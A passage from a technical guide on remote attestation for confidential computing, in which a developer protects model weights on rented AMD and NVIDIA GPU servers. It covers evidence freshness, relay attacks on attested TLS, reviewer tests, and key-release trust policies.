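If the rented server has H100s with 80 GB of memory each, the 140 GB of weights won't fit on one. Hopper supports either one GPU or eight per virtual machine, so the virtual machine has to take all eight, along with the four NVSwitch chips that connect them. NVIDIA states that attestation in this mode covers both the GPUs and the switches. The verifier therefore has 13 devices to check: the processor, eight GPUs and four switches.

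Hopper leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted, so anyone who can intercept it on the circuit board or at a switch could read or alter it. When a server splits a model across GPUs, this traffic consists mostly of intermediate results computed from users' prompts, although the software may also copy weights this way. A developer who accepts Hopper therefore has to trust the people with physical access to the server. Blackwell reduces this dependence, but NVIDIA's list of GPU claims has no entry for NVLink encryption, so measured software should confirm that the encryption is on before loading the weights.

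An optional claim in NVIDIA's format lists each GPU's interfaces to the switches. On an H100 server, each of the eight GPUs connects to all four switches, so the verifier can check whether their lists are consistent. Consistent lists are useful evidence that the GPUs share a board, but they don't show which processor is using the GPUs.

An ordinary network card or disk needs no attestation if the virtual machine encrypts everything before the device receives it. A network card needs its own evidence if it can read private memory or handle unencrypted data, which can happen when GPUs in different servers exchange data directly. The draft by Poirier and colleagues has a format for such evidence that covers network adapters as well as GPUs. It also permits entries for older devices that can't attest. These entries contain little more than a vendor number and a device number, so a policy should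 not treat a device as verified just because the token lists it.

### One verifier or several

On a server with an Intel processor, the developer could use Intel Trust Authority, an online verifier. It checks the TDX evidence itself and forwards evidence from up to eight GPUs to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a signed token. Intel's service then checks the token's certificate and includes the token's claims in a combined result.

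Each company then appraises its own hardware, but releasing the key depends on two online services. Intel warns that Trust Authority issues no token if NVIDIA's service is unavailable or times out, and that the nonce can expire during a long delay. Intel also offers a local GPU verifier, which avoids the call to NVIDIA's attestation service but still needs manifests and revocation responses from NVIDIA.

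Combining the results in one token doesn't guarantee that anyone has compared them. In Intel's sample of a combined token, the overall GPU result is "true" while the processor's status is "OutOfDate". The overall result covers only the GPUs, so a policy that checked nothing else would accept an outdated processor. NVIDIA's current documentation gives "fail" as the value for mismatched measurements, but Intel's sample token has "comparison-fail". This difference is another reason for a policy to require "success".

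If two verifiers send separate results to the key-release service, that service has to check that both results are for the same server. Otherwise, an attacker could pair a good processor result from one server with good GPU results from another. The service needs the GPU nonces and device identities for this check, which a bare "pass" from each verifier doesn't include.

For the AMD server, the best arrangement is a single verifier that the developer controls. It can check AMD's report directly, check the GPUs' reports with NVIDIA's attestation software, and then apply the rule for all nine reports. The developer has to maintain code for both vendors' formats, but the checks that link the devices are all in one place.

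A common evidence format would make such a verifier simpler. The draft by Poirier and colleagues defines a single token with an entry for each device and one nonce for all of them. Each entry's name comes from the device's certificate, so two reports from the same GPU should produce the same name, and a valid token can't contain the same name twice. The verifier still has to check the names against the certificates. The IETF's attestation working group had adopted the draft by September 2026, but it is not yet a standard.

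### Measured costs

The combined attestation is fast. In *EnclaveX*, attesting an Intel TDX virtual machine with one H200 took an average of 1.16 seconds over 100 runs. The verifier ran on the same host and had cached Intel's certificates. It also skipped any GPU measurements it didn't recognise, and part of the processor check because the processor was a pre-production model. A production check over a network would take longer. Even so, if each of eight GPUs took as long as the whole test, the total would be about nine seconds, much less than the 70 seconds the developer might take to hash the weights.

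The ongoing slowdown from encryption matters more, and measurements of it differ widely. *EnclaveX* found that confidential mode cut a small language model's throughput by 63 percent when the server handled one request at a time and by 35 percent when it handled 64 at once. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models on the same machine with protection on and off, and found a loss of only about 1 to 3 percent on a well-configured server with up to eight B200s.

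Software configuration probably explains much of the difference. The processor must send an encrypted command each time it submits work to the GPU, which increased the time per submission from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds in Asad and Grunseid's test. Generating one token can require many submissions. A synthetic test with 181 submissions per step took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode, but only 1.04 times as long when the software recorded the whole step as a CUDA graph and submitted it at once. With unsuitable settings, their B200s also lost 30 to 40 percent of their performance. But the two papers used different GPUs, models and serving software, so configuration may not account for the entire gap.

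NVLink encryption reduces performance more as traffic between GPUs grows. For a model with 229 billion parameters, Asad and Grunseid measured a performance loss of about 1.5 percent on four GPUs and 3 percent on eight. The loss for training on eight GPUs was 10 to 13 percent, because the GPUs exchange much more data. Asad and Grunseid did not measure attestation time or traffic between servers.

The same measurements are a reason to use fewer GPUs where possible. The 229-billion-parameter model ran on four B200s at 94 percent of its eight-GPU throughput. A B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, so the developer's 140 GB of weights would fit on one, with 43 GB left for users' conversations and other working data. The verifier would then need two reports instead of nine, and there would be no NVLink traffic to protect. If one GPU were too slow, the developer could run eight virtual machines with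 one GPU each. But every GPU would then hold the complete model, so one compromised GPU could leak all of it instead of an eighth.

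## Proving that evidence is fresh and belongs to this connection

Nine matching reports show that a processor and eight GPUs were in an acceptable state when they signed. But the provider could have saved the reports last month, or could be forwarding them from another machine. The developer therefore has three more questions to settle:

- Did the server produce the evidence recently?
- Does the verifier's result still apply when the developer acts on it?
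- Is the attested machine the one at the other end of the connection?

Evidence can be fresh without belonging to this connection. For example, a nonce can prove that some genuine server signed a report ten seconds ago without showing that the developer is connected to that server.

### Nonces, timestamps and epoch identifiers

The RATS architecture by Birkholz and colleagues describes three ways to show that evidence is recent. In each, the attester signs evidence containing a value that the verifier can check. The settings below are examples.

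| Value in the evidence | Example setting | Oldest evidence that passes |
|---|---|---|
| A nonce that the verifier has just sent | Each nonce expires after 60 seconds | 60 seconds |
| The time of signing | Maximum age of 5 minutes, with clocks up to 30 seconds apart | 5.5 minutes |
| An epoch identifier, a random value that a central service sends to everyone at intervals | A new identifier every 10 minutes, with the current and previous ones accepted | 20 minutes |

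A nonce requires an extra exchange of messages, and the verifier has to store it until the evidence arrives or the nonce expires. Storage is rarely a problem. If 10,000 servers attest every four hours, the verifier holds about 42 unexpired nonces at a time. The extra exchange matters more for a server with many clients, because the server must produce a new hardware report for each client that sends its own nonce.

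Timestamps avoid the exchange, but the attester needs a clock that the provider can't set. AMD's report has no time field, so the guest would have to add the time, which a virtual machine usually gets from its host. A provider that moved the clock forward by a month could collect evidence today that would look new a month later.

With epoch identifiers, the verifier stores only two values, however many servers it checks. But somebody has to run a service to distribute the identifiers, and anyone can replay evidence until its identifier expires. A provider could also block new identifiers from reaching the verifier, so the verifier should reject all evidence once the next identifier is overdue.

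The developer has one server and one verifier, so a nonce is the obvious choice, and the challenges for the eight GPUs can be derived from it. The nonce shows only that the signature is new, since the launch measurement still dates from when the virtual machine started.

A nonce also has to be unpredictable. The verifier in Keylime, an open-source attestation system for machines with TPMs, always sent the same nonce, according to Corgea's *Keylime has a hardcoded attestation challenge nonce that allows replay attacks*. So an attacker with administrator rights on a monitored machine could collect valid evidence and replay it later.

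### A verifier that did not compare the nonce

Even a good nonce is useless if nobody checks it. Sokolov (2026) came across this problem while testing a way to make AI agents' records more credible, described in the individual IETF draft *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures*. When an agent makes a payment, for instance, its software can sign a record of the payment, the authority for it and the outcome. Because the same software makes the payment and writes the record, the draft links the record to evidence about the machine the software runs on.

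For the test, Sokolov created an attestation key in a software TPM and recorded a hash of an action's outcome as one of the measurements. The TPM signed the measurements together with a nonce. Sokolov then submitted the evidence to a local copy of Veraison, an open-source verifier, after giving it the public key and the expected measurements in a CoRIM manifest.

| Evidence submitted | Veraison's overall result | Score for the software's state |
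|---|---|---|
| The expected state | Affirming | 2 (affirming) |
| A changed measurement | Contraindicated | 33 (warning) |
| One changed byte in the signed data | Contraindicated | 99 (signature problem) |

Veraison accepted the good state and rejected the other two. In the second case, the individual score was only a warning, so a relying party that tolerated warnings and ignored the overall result would have accepted the changed measurement.

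Veraison's reference scheme for TPMs checked the signature and the measurements, but neither it nor Sokolov's surrounding software compared the nonce in the evidence with the session's nonce. An old report with a valid signature and the right measurements could therefore have passed, though Sokolov did not submit a replay.

To fix this, the scheme has to extract the nonce from the signed evidence and make it available to the policy. The policy then has to compare it with the nonce stored for the session and reject the evidence if the two differ. If the verifier can't do this, the surrounding application must compare the nonces and reject the evidence on a mismatch.

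The test had no hardware root of trust, so it shows how a verifier handles evidence but not how well a chip protects its key. Sokolov also stresses that the flaw was in a community-maintained reference scheme, not in a production service. That distinction is fair to Veraison, but companies often start from reference code, and any that copied this scheme would have the same omission.

In the experiment, Sokolov linked the record to the machine by putting the outcome's hash into the measurements, so a changed outcome no longer matches what the TPM signed. If the record merely referred to the hardware evidence, somebody could write a different outcome and attach the same reference. Including the hash still doesn't prove that the payment happened, because the TPM signs whatever hash it receives.

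### When a result stops applying

The relying party must also decide whether the verifier's result is fresh enough, because the age of the result adds to the age of the evidence. Suppose the verifier accepts evidence up to one minute old and issues a result that is valid for an hour. A service that uses the result just before it expires may be relying on evidence that is almost 61 minutes old. A strict nonce check therefore gains little if results stay valid all day.

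Besides expiry, Sokolov has the relying party check that the result belongs to this exact request and, where the application requires it, that nobody has used it before. In the payment example, replaying a result one second after its first use could pay the supplier twice.

The developer's key-release service acts on each attestation result immediately, so the result can expire after 30 seconds and be valid for only one key release. The trust policy separately sets how often a running server must attest again.

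### Putting the connection's public key in the evidence

Most clients reach an AI service over Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that secures websites. In the opening exchange, called the handshake, client and server agree on secret keys for the connection. The server also presents a certificate containing a public key, and signs the handshake with the matching private key.

Attested TLS connects this to the hardware evidence, usually as follows:

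1. Software in the virtual machine generates the TLS key pair.
2. It puts a hash of the public key, often together with the client's nonce, into the guest's field of the hardware report.
3. The server presents the public key and the evidence to the client.
4. The client checks the evidence, hashes the public key it received and compares the two hashes.
5. The server's signature on the handshake shows that it holds the private key.

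*Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) did this for Intel's SGX by putting the necessary information in the certificate, so the TLS software needed only small changes.

The key must be tied to the measurements as well as to the chip. In Constellation, Edgeless Systems' product for confidential computing clusters, the evidence linked the key to a TPM but not to that TPM's measurements. GitLab's *User data in TPM attestation vulnerable to MITM* (2023) reports that a privileged insider at the cloud provider could therefore have added a machine they controlled to a customer's cluster. Version 2.5.2 fixed the problem.

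A newer design, TLSLatch, uses the temporary public value $Y$ that the server generates for each connection. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) defines the binding as

$$b = H\big(\text{Encode}(\text{server-role tag},\ \text{group},\ Y)\big)$$

where the group is the mathematical setting for the key exchange. The evidence contains $b$, and the client recomputes it from the $Y$ in its own handshake. Because $Y$ travels in the open, anybody could ask for evidence about somebody else's value. TLSLatch therefore attests a value only after observing that a TLS connection inside the virtual machine produced it.

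The developer's key release depends less on TLS than most services do, because the key-release service encrypts the model weights' decryption key so that only the attested machine can read it. Customers send their prompts without this protection, over TLS, to whichever machine is at the other end of the connection.

### Diversion and relay attacks on attested TLS

Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led research on two ways a client can send data to the wrong machine even after all its checks pass.

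In a diversion attack, the client ends up connected to a different server from the one it wanted. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, 2026) found this vulnerability in designs that replace the ordinary TLS certificate with attestation evidence. In these designs, the client learns what a server is running but doesn't check whose server it is.

In a relay attack, the client connects to the attacker, who presents evidence from a genuine machine. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, used ProVerif, a tool that analyses mathematical models of security protocols, to look for such attacks on seven methods for binding evidence to a connection during the handshake. They found that none of the seven was secure.

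| | What the server puts in the evidence | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The client's TLS nonce, part of every handshake | Meta's Private Processing, as of July 2026 |
| 2 | A separate nonce that the client sends for attestation | |
| 3 | The early exporter, a value computed from the client's first message | |
| 4 | The server's public key | |
| 5 | The attestation nonce and the early exporter | |
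| 6 | The attestation nonce and the public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, Meta's updated specification |
| 7 | The attestation nonce, the public key and the early exporter | An earlier version of an IETF draft |

The attacker in this model controls the network between client and server. That is enough to defeat methods 1 and 2, because the attacker can forward the client's nonce to a genuine server and return its evidence. Methods 4, 6 and 7 fail only if the attacker also has the server's private TLS key.

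This distinction matters for judging CVE-2026-33697, a flaw in Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* covers versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel hardware. It states that an attacker must first extract the private TLS key, through physical access or by exploiting what the processor leaks as it runs.

An attacker can also obtain that key in simpler ways. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko et al., 2026) includes badly generated keys in its attacker model. Some AMD Zen 5 processors, for example, could return insufficiently random numbers while signalling success, and the evidence would not reveal this.

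The CVE has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, higher than the scores of several recent hardware attacks, and the same draft concludes that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The scores are weak support for that conclusion because, according to NVD, an attacker first needs something like one of those hardware attacks to get the TLS key, and because a stolen private key also lets someone impersonate an ordinary website. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that all seven methods failed but doesn't mention the stolen key.

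The criticism is much stronger for systems that bind only a nonce, because they fail even when every key is safe. In July, the researchers placed Meta's system for WhatsApp in this group. Trail of Bits had reviewed it at length without finding the relay attack. In *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a message to the IETF's TLS mailing list, Sardar says the review missed the attack because it did not use formal methods.

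### Replies from vendors and the IETF

The researchers first reported the problem to a vendor in October 2025. The replies since then, most of them listed in the September draft by Sardar and colleagues, differ a good deal:

- *Cocos AI* acknowledged the limitation publicly in February 2026 and issued an advisory in March. There was no patch when the CVE appeared. In August it published two more advisories, one of them for accepting AMD evidence with an empty or missing field for guest data.
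- *Privasys*, another vendor, published several advisories in September, archived its handshake-based code and moved to attestation after the handshake.
- *The Confidential Computing Consortium*, an industry group, saw its prototype archived in July. A day later, the draft that the prototype implemented was withdrawn from the IETF by its authors. A successor draft with a changed binding remains, and Sardar and colleagues argue that it still allows relay attacks.
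- *Edgeless Systems* published an advisory for Contrast in July.

The draft lists no reply from Meta, and in September it still counted Meta's system and Contrast as vulnerable.

OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) describes a wider problem than a stolen TLS key. Contrast accepted valid evidence from any genuine machine with the right firmware and software. An attacker who could intercept the traffic needed only one genuine machine, anywhere, from which they could extract secrets or forge reports. A better TLS binding doesn't stop this attack, because a forged report can contain any value the client expects. To stop it, the developer needs the list of known machines.

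*TEE Anchor* makes a similar case for having an organisation vouch for its machines. It argues that an attacker cannot get the private key needed for a relay attack if the evidence covers the server's certificate and the organisation prevents physical attacks. This argument depends on *TEE Anchor*'s assumption that the software is free of leaks.

### Attesting after the handshake

The researchers recommend sending the evidence after the handshake, when both sides share secrets unique to this connection. TLS has a function called an exporter that derives a value from those secrets, and the server can include that value in its evidence.

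Suppose an attacker has copied the server's private TLS key and sits between the server and the client. The attacker now has two connections with different secrets. The genuine server's evidence contains the value for its connection to the attacker, but the client expects the value for its own connection. The values don't match, so the client refuses the connection even though the attacker holds the key.

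In a presentation to the IETF, Sardar and a colleague (listed as Usama and Tiru, 2026) describe a version of the proposal that leaves the TLS handshake unchanged. After the handshake, the client asks the server to authenticate again, and the server includes the evidence in its answer.

If attestation waits until after the handshake, the connection already works before anyone has checked the machine. According to the minutes of the IETF's *SEAT* working group, Paul Wouters asked how to stop an application from using the connection before attestation has succeeded. Putting the evidence in the handshake avoids this problem. Sardar's formal results at that meeting covered only attestation before and during the handshake. Since Sardar also co-wrote the post-handshake design, the developer should look for a proof of that design as well as the attacks on its rivals.

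For the key release, the developer can add the exporter value $E$ to the hash that the virtual machine places in AMD's report:

$$u = \text{SHA-512}\big(\text{"CPU"} \,\|\, N \,\|\, K \,\|\, E \,\|\, R_1 \,\|\, \cdots \,\|\, R_8\big)$$

The other terms are the same as before. The key-release service computes $E$ from its own end of the connection and passes it to the verifier, so someone who steals the private half of the guest's key $K$ can't reuse the server's evidence on another connection. The guest should also erase that private half once it has opened the message.

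### Tests for a reviewer

Most of the failures above are missing comparisons, which a reviewer can find by submitting evidence that the verifier should reject. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108269* (2026) records a missing comparison in Privasys's client libraries before version 0.5.0, where the verifiers accepted evidence that didn't belong to the TLS session.

| Test | What the reviewer submits | Who must refuse it |
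|---|---|---|
| Replayed evidence | Genuine evidence from an earlier session, in answer to a new nonce | The verifier |
| Expired result | A genuine result just after its expiry | The key-release service |
| Reused result | A current result that has already released a key | The key-release service |
| Wrong session key | Evidence with the current nonce but another connection's public key | The verifier |
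| Missing binding | Genuine evidence with an empty field for guest data | The verifier |
| Unlisted machine | Valid evidence from a genuine server that is not on the developer's list | The verifier |

The reviewer should start with a case that passes and then change one thing at a time. Otherwise the verifier may refuse the evidence for a reason the test wasn't meant to check. For example, if the saved evidence in the replay test is a year old, the verifier might refuse it because a certificate has expired and never check the nonce. Evidence saved a few minutes earlier is a better test.

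The expired result needs the same care. Editing the date on a signed result breaks the signature, so the service would refuse it even if it never checked dates. A better test is to have a test verifier issue a result that lasts ten seconds and wait for it to expire. To test the wrong session key, you can use a test version of the guest software that requests a report with the right nonce and the wrong key. The test verifier has to accept that version's launch measurement, or it will refuse the evidence because of the measurement instead of the key.

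Sokolov recommends recording the exact input and the layer that should reject it, because a single "valid" or "invalid" result doesn't show where the fault is. For an attested TLS client, the reviewer should also delay the verifier's answer and watch the connection to check that the client sends no prompt or key before the answer arrives.

The developer should repeat the tests whenever the verifier, the guest software or the TLS library changes. Cocos AI, for example, rebuilt its attested TLS in version 0.7.0, but according to NVD the redesign did not fix the relay weakness.

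## Writing the deployer's trust policy

A verifier that passes these tests can establish which processor and GPUs signed the evidence, when they signed it, and what software they measured, but not whether the server should get the key. A university running a freely available model could reasonably accept any genuine AMD server, while the developer should reject most of them. Someone has to write down which roots, firmware versions, measurements, machines and verifiers are sufficient for each action.

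The developer's policy covers releasing the key and letting a running server continue. Releasing the key is irreversible. The rules for letting a server continue can be looser, because the developer can reverse that decision at the next attestation.

### The policy for the rented server

The version numbers and times here are examples.

| Line | To release the key | To keep serving |
|---|---|---|
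| Roots and intermediates | AMD's root for Genoa processors and its intermediate for single-chip keys; the developer's own copy of NVIDIA's root | The same |
| Processor firmware | Microcode 210 and SNP firmware 29 or later, but nothing above AMD's latest release | The previous minimum for 14 days after the developer raises it |
| Software | A launch measurement on the release list, with debugging off | A launch measurement on the serving list, with debugging off |
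| GPUs | Exactly eight different GPUs in confidential mode, with every NVIDIA comparison reported as "success" | The same |
| Combination | An approved set of image, driver and GPU firmware | The same |
| Machines | The processor and all eight GPUs on the developer's list (plus four switches on an H100 server) | The same |
| Site | A signed statement, under 90 days old, placing those machines in the named data centre | The same |
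| Age | A nonce under 60 seconds old, an unused result under 30 seconds old, and revocation answers under 6 hours old | A new attestation every four hours, with revocation answers under 24 hours old |
| Verifier | A result from the developer's own verifier, running a listed build and the current policy | The same |

The first line leaves out Milan because researchers have extracted its key seeds. It also leaves out the intermediate for the shared VLEK, because anyone who copied the VLEK could sign a report containing any identifier on the list of machines.

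The policy's line on site is the hardest to check. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that attestation certifies what code is running but not where. Its design ties a confidential virtual machine's evidence to the host's TPM, to show that both come from the same physical machine in a known data centre. The prototype runs on Google's Intel TDX servers, so the developer can't simply use it with an AMD processor.

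Another way to check a chip's location is to time its replies to servers in known places. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to regulate AI through its chips, rates the software version of this method as feasible in the near term. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies after time $t$ is at most $ct/2$ from the server. A reply within 2 milliseconds puts the chip within 300 km. This can distinguish Frankfurt from Singapore, but not a data centre from a warehouse across the street.

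For now, the developer needs somebody to vouch for the site. The provider can sign a statement, or an independent auditor can visit the rack and record the identifiers. The provider could lie, but the developer already depends on the provider's guards to prevent physical attacks.

*TrustMee* (2026) describes a verifier that runs each hardware platform's checking code in a sandbox. The sandbox protects the verifier's host from malicious code, but an approved component with a bug can still produce wrong results for its platform. In the policy's verifier line, the developer should therefore list approved builds of the AMD and NVIDIA checking code as well as the verifier's signing key.

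### Failures and emergency exceptions

| What failed | A server requesting the key | A server already running |
|---|---|---|
| Expired nonce or result | Refuse, and allow a new attempt | Request new evidence at once |
| Revocation service unreachable | Refuse once stored answers are too old | Keep serving, and alert the security team |
| Firmware below the minimum | Refuse until the provider updates it | Stop after the 14 days |
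| Wrong measurement, debugging on, or a GPU out of confidential mode | Refuse and investigate | Stop sending prompts, and replace the server |
| Invalid signature, revoked key or unlisted machine | Refuse and investigate | Stop sending prompts, and treat the weights as exposed |

Spina and colleagues recommend replacing a failed machine with a fresh deployment instead of repairing it in place. The replacement must complete a full attestation and can't inherit the old machine's access. Revoking keys protects data that a failed workload hasn't decrypted yet, but not weights already in memory, so their claim that revocation leaves the workload "effectively" inert is only partly right.

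The MITRE framework has no rule for emergencies, so the developer has to write one. The main danger is that the provider can create an emergency, by switching off servers or blocking traffic to the revocation service, and then ask for an exception to restore service. No exception should therefore waive a check that protects the weights from the provider: the signatures, the debug setting, the software measurement, the GPUs' mode or the list of machines.

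An exception might reasonably extend the age limit for revocation responses from 6 to 24 hours during an outage at NVIDIA. It should name one server and one line of the policy, expire within a day, and require two signatures. The expiry stops further releases but does not undo earlier ones. If the provider replaces a broken processor, the developer should add the new one to the list through the normal procedure, however urgent the repair.

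### Deciding four submissions

Suppose a server's processor and eight GPUs are on the list, its firmware and software match, and the result is 10 seconds old. The server complies, so the key-release service encrypts the key to the virtual machine's public key and marks the result as used.

Suppose everything matches except the SNP firmware, which is at level 28 when the minimum is 29. The service refuses, even though the microcode is well above its minimum, and reports which component is too old so that the provider can update it. If the server was already running when the minimum rose from 28 to 29, the provider has 14 days to update it.

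Suppose all eight GPUs are genuine and listed, but one has confidential mode turned off. The measured software in the virtual machine reads each GPU's mode from the driver and includes it in the data that AMD's report covers. The service rejects the whole server because that GPU would hold 17.5 GB of weights without protection. After the provider corrects the mode, the server must attest again from the beginning.

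The service refuses a machine with genuine hardware, current firmware and the developer's own software image if none of its identifiers is on the list and nobody has vouched for its location. The evidence would look the same whether the machine was a spare server that the provider forgot to register or one in a laboratory with equipment attached to its memory. The evidence also wouldn't change if somebody moved a listed server to that laboratory. Only the site statement could reveal the move, up to 90 days late, so the provider's contract should require notice before any listed machine moves.

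### Graded results

The developer's verifier could send a simple yes or no, but other services may need to know how serious a problem is. Voit, Birkholz and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions*, an IETF draft known as AR4SI, define a common scale so that relying parties can apply one policy to different kinds of hardware. The verifier assigns one number to each aspect of the machine that it has appraised:

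| Tier | Standard values | Non-standard values |
|---|---|---|
| None: no conclusion, or the verifier malfunctioned | −1, 0 and 1 | |
| Affirming | 2 to 31 | −2 to −32 |
| Warning | 32 to 95 | −33 to −96 |
| Contraindicated: explicitly untrustworthy | 96 to 127 | −97 to −128 |

The eight aspects are the machine's individual identity, configuration, loaded programs, file system, hardware, memory protection, protection of stored secrets, and sources of data. If several values fit an aspect, the verifier must choose one from the worst tier.

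A policy can't accept every number below 32, because −100 is contraindicated and 0 means the verifier has no conclusion. Checking only the tier can also be too coarse. For loaded programs, 2 and 3 are both affirming, but 2 means the verifier recognised everything loaded during and after start-up, while 3 covers start-up only. If the inference server arrives in a container after start-up, the developer needs a 2.

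The draft suggests that the relying party discard aspects its policy doesn't use, then admit the machine if every mandatory aspect is affirming and no disqualifying aspect is contraindicated. A warning therefore blocks the machine if it is on a mandatory aspect, but not if it is on an aspect that the policy lists only as disqualifying.

None of the eight aspects covers location or the number of GPUs, so the developer has to check those separately. The draft still leaves open how to combine results from several verifiers, and its security considerations section is a placeholder. The May 2026 version expired on November 19, so a profile that uses the scale should name the exact version.

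### MITRE's rule for combining verdicts

Spina and colleagues use fewer grades and a fixed rule. Their framework has a platform layer for the processor and GPUs, an image layer for the software, and a runtime layer for the kernel and applications. The platform and image layers can only pass or fail, while the runtime layer can also raise an alert.

| Verdicts | Overall result | Action |
|---|---|---|
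| Every active layer passes | Pass | Keep access |
| At least one alert, and no failure | Alert | Keep access and notify the relying party |
| Any layer or any single GPU fails | Fail | Revoke access immediately |

The owners of each layer's policy decide what counts as a failure, but nobody may change how the verdicts combine. This prevents an administrator from passing a server with one failed GPU because the other seven are good. However, layers that the operator hasn't enabled don't count, so a server could pass after checking only its hardware. GPUs don't count either if the policy makes them optional and the server has none. The developer should require the platform and image layers by name and make GPU attestation compulsory.

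The two schemes and the developer's policy disagree about the four submissions:

| Submission | Developer's policy | AR4SI | MITRE's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | Release | Affirming | Pass |
| Outdated firmware with a known flaw | Refuse until updated | Warning: hardware, 32 | Fail |
| One GPU out of confidential mode | Refuse | Contraindicated: protection of memory, 96 | Fail |
| Unlisted machine at an unknown site | Refuse | Contraindicated if the verifier has the list of machines (identity, 97), otherwise affirming | Pass |

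The last row matters most because MITRE's matrix includes no verdict on where a machine is or who owns it. The framework relies on the cloud provider's own security to prevent physical attacks, and at an unknown site there may be no cloud provider. A developer who released keys on MITRE's overall result alone would send the weights to any well-patched server in the world that ran the right image.

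### When a warning should still release a key

Refusing to release the key usually costs little compared with a mistake. Suppose a day without the server costs the developer $20,000, and losing the weights would cost $50 million. Releasing the key despite a warning is then worthwhile only if it adds less than 0.04 percentage points to the chance of losing the weights. Few people could estimate such a small probability for a known firmware flaw, so the developer should refuse.

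The policy should still release the key after a warning if the problem can't expose the weights. AR4SI assigns a warning when a machine uses data from unattested sources. A public chatbot will always do this, because its users' phones don't attest, but that input doesn't affect whether the provider can read the weights. Similarly, a flaw that only lets the host crash the virtual machine gives the provider no new power, since it can already switch the server off.

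A 32 for hardware doesn't by itself identify the flaw, which could be a harmless crash or a way to read protected memory. The draft lets the verifier attach supporting evidence for each number, but a key-release service that interpreted this evidence would be doing the verifier's job. It's simpler for the security team to examine the flaw once and, if it is harmless, mark that firmware version as acceptable in the verifier's policy. The verifier then returns an affirming result, and the log records who made the decision.

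Warnings are more useful for running servers and for keys that expire. If a server with a warning needs a one-hour credential for a document database, the developer can issue it while investigating the warning.

### Who may change the policy

As with the reference values, anyone who can edit the policy can approve an image that copies the weights. The provider shouldn't have sole control of the policy, because one of its employees could then start such an image on a listed server, and the image would pass every check.

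NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the duties for running one company's proprietary model on another's infrastructure:

| Party | What it controls | What it should not have |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The weights, the virtual machine's image and the conditions for releasing keys | Access to the customer's infrastructure, stored data or logs |
| Customer that owns the data | Who may use the service, and what it may log or keep | Readable weights or keys |
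| Platform operator | The host, firmware updates, networking and start-up | Readable weights, keys or memory |
| Supplier of the confidential-computing software | The attestation client and measurement tools | Production keys, unless it also runs a trusted key-release service |
| Application developer | The gateway, prompt handling and user permissions | Readable weights or keys |
| Key-release authority | Reference values, the verifier's policy and the key service | Administration of the host or virtual machine |

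The parties agree on signed software, permitted network connections, logging rules and the key-release policy, without having to show each other all their source code. But NVIDIA notes that code handling customers' data may still need a source review or audit.

In the running example, the cloud provider is the platform operator and the developer is both model provider and key-release authority. The developer can reasonably hold both roles because it owns the weights. The provider can still propose changes, since it knows when new firmware will reach the servers. But it shouldn't host the key-release service. If it did so on ordinary servers, its administrators would control both the machine that requests the key and the one that releases it.

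NVIDIA lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats that its design does not stop. The developer can reduce this risk by requiring several people to take part in each change:

1. An engineer proposes the change and gives the reason and an expiry date.
2. A test system runs the four submissions and the reviewer's replay tests against the new policy, and shows which decisions would change.
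3. Two people from different teams sign the exact file. Neither may be the engineer who proposed it.
4. The key-release service checks both signatures and accepts the policy only if its version number is higher than the current one. Otherwise, somebody could restore an old policy that still has valid signatures.
5. The service records the change in an append-only log, with a copy that its own administrators can't edit.

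The service should enforce these rules in code rather than through a written procedure. Its own software also needs protection, because an administrator who can replace it can remove the signature check. Running the service in a TEE makes such a replacement detectable, but also exposes the service to the hardware's weaknesses.

Spina and colleagues warn that a misconfigured or tampered verifier could issue validly signed passes for workloads that should fail. They suggest measuring the verifier's loaded policy and including its hash in the evidence, so that the key-release service can check which policy produced a result.

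Each decision also needs a record. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* specifies that the key service reports a release, a denial or a dependency error, along with the key identifier, request identifier and policy version. The attestation logs also identify the reference values, and no log may contain prompts, responses, keys or model data. The developer should add the server's hardware identifiers and also store the attestation evidence.

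MITRE's framework publishes verdicts in a public append-only log, so anyone can catch a service that sends one verdict to a customer and logs another. This check would miss a service that records the same false verdict in both places, so the log can supplement control over the policy but can't replace it.

### The same evidence for a developer, a user and an inspector

Spina and colleagues describe three positions a relying party can take on intermediaries between it and the chip. A provider-inclusive party accepts verification services run by the cloud provider or the hardware maker. A provider-limited party accepts only some of these services. A provider-independent party accepts only certificate chains that lead directly to the chip maker's root.

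Their default for a company in the developer's position is provider-limited. One common version of that stance accepts the cloud provider's service and excludes the hardware maker's, which is the opposite of what a developer who distrusts the cloud provider needs. This developer should accept direct chains and, if it accepts any service, only NVIDIA's for the GPUs.

An end user of the developer's chatbot didn't choose the cloud, so the framework's default is provider-independent, and the user's software has to check the AMD and NVIDIA chains itself. The user's bigger problem is that the developer wrote the image. A program that protects the weights but saves every prompt would satisfy the developer's policy, and NVIDIA lists such logging among the things confidential computing doesn't prevent. In MITRE's model, users see a summary of the firmware and the overall status, but not the hashes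 of the virtual machine's image or containers. A cautious user also needs the image's hash, and needs someone independent to have examined the matching code.

| | Model developer | End user | Foreign inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the party wants | Secret weights | Secret prompts | A true account of what the machines computed |
| Main suspect | The cloud provider's software and remote staff | The cloud provider and the developer | The machines' owner |
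| Who has physical control | A provider with a reputation to lose | The same provider | The suspect |
| Decision on the compliant submission | Release the key | Send prompts if a trusted reviewer has examined the image | Accept it as a claim about one server, and check the seals and the other servers |
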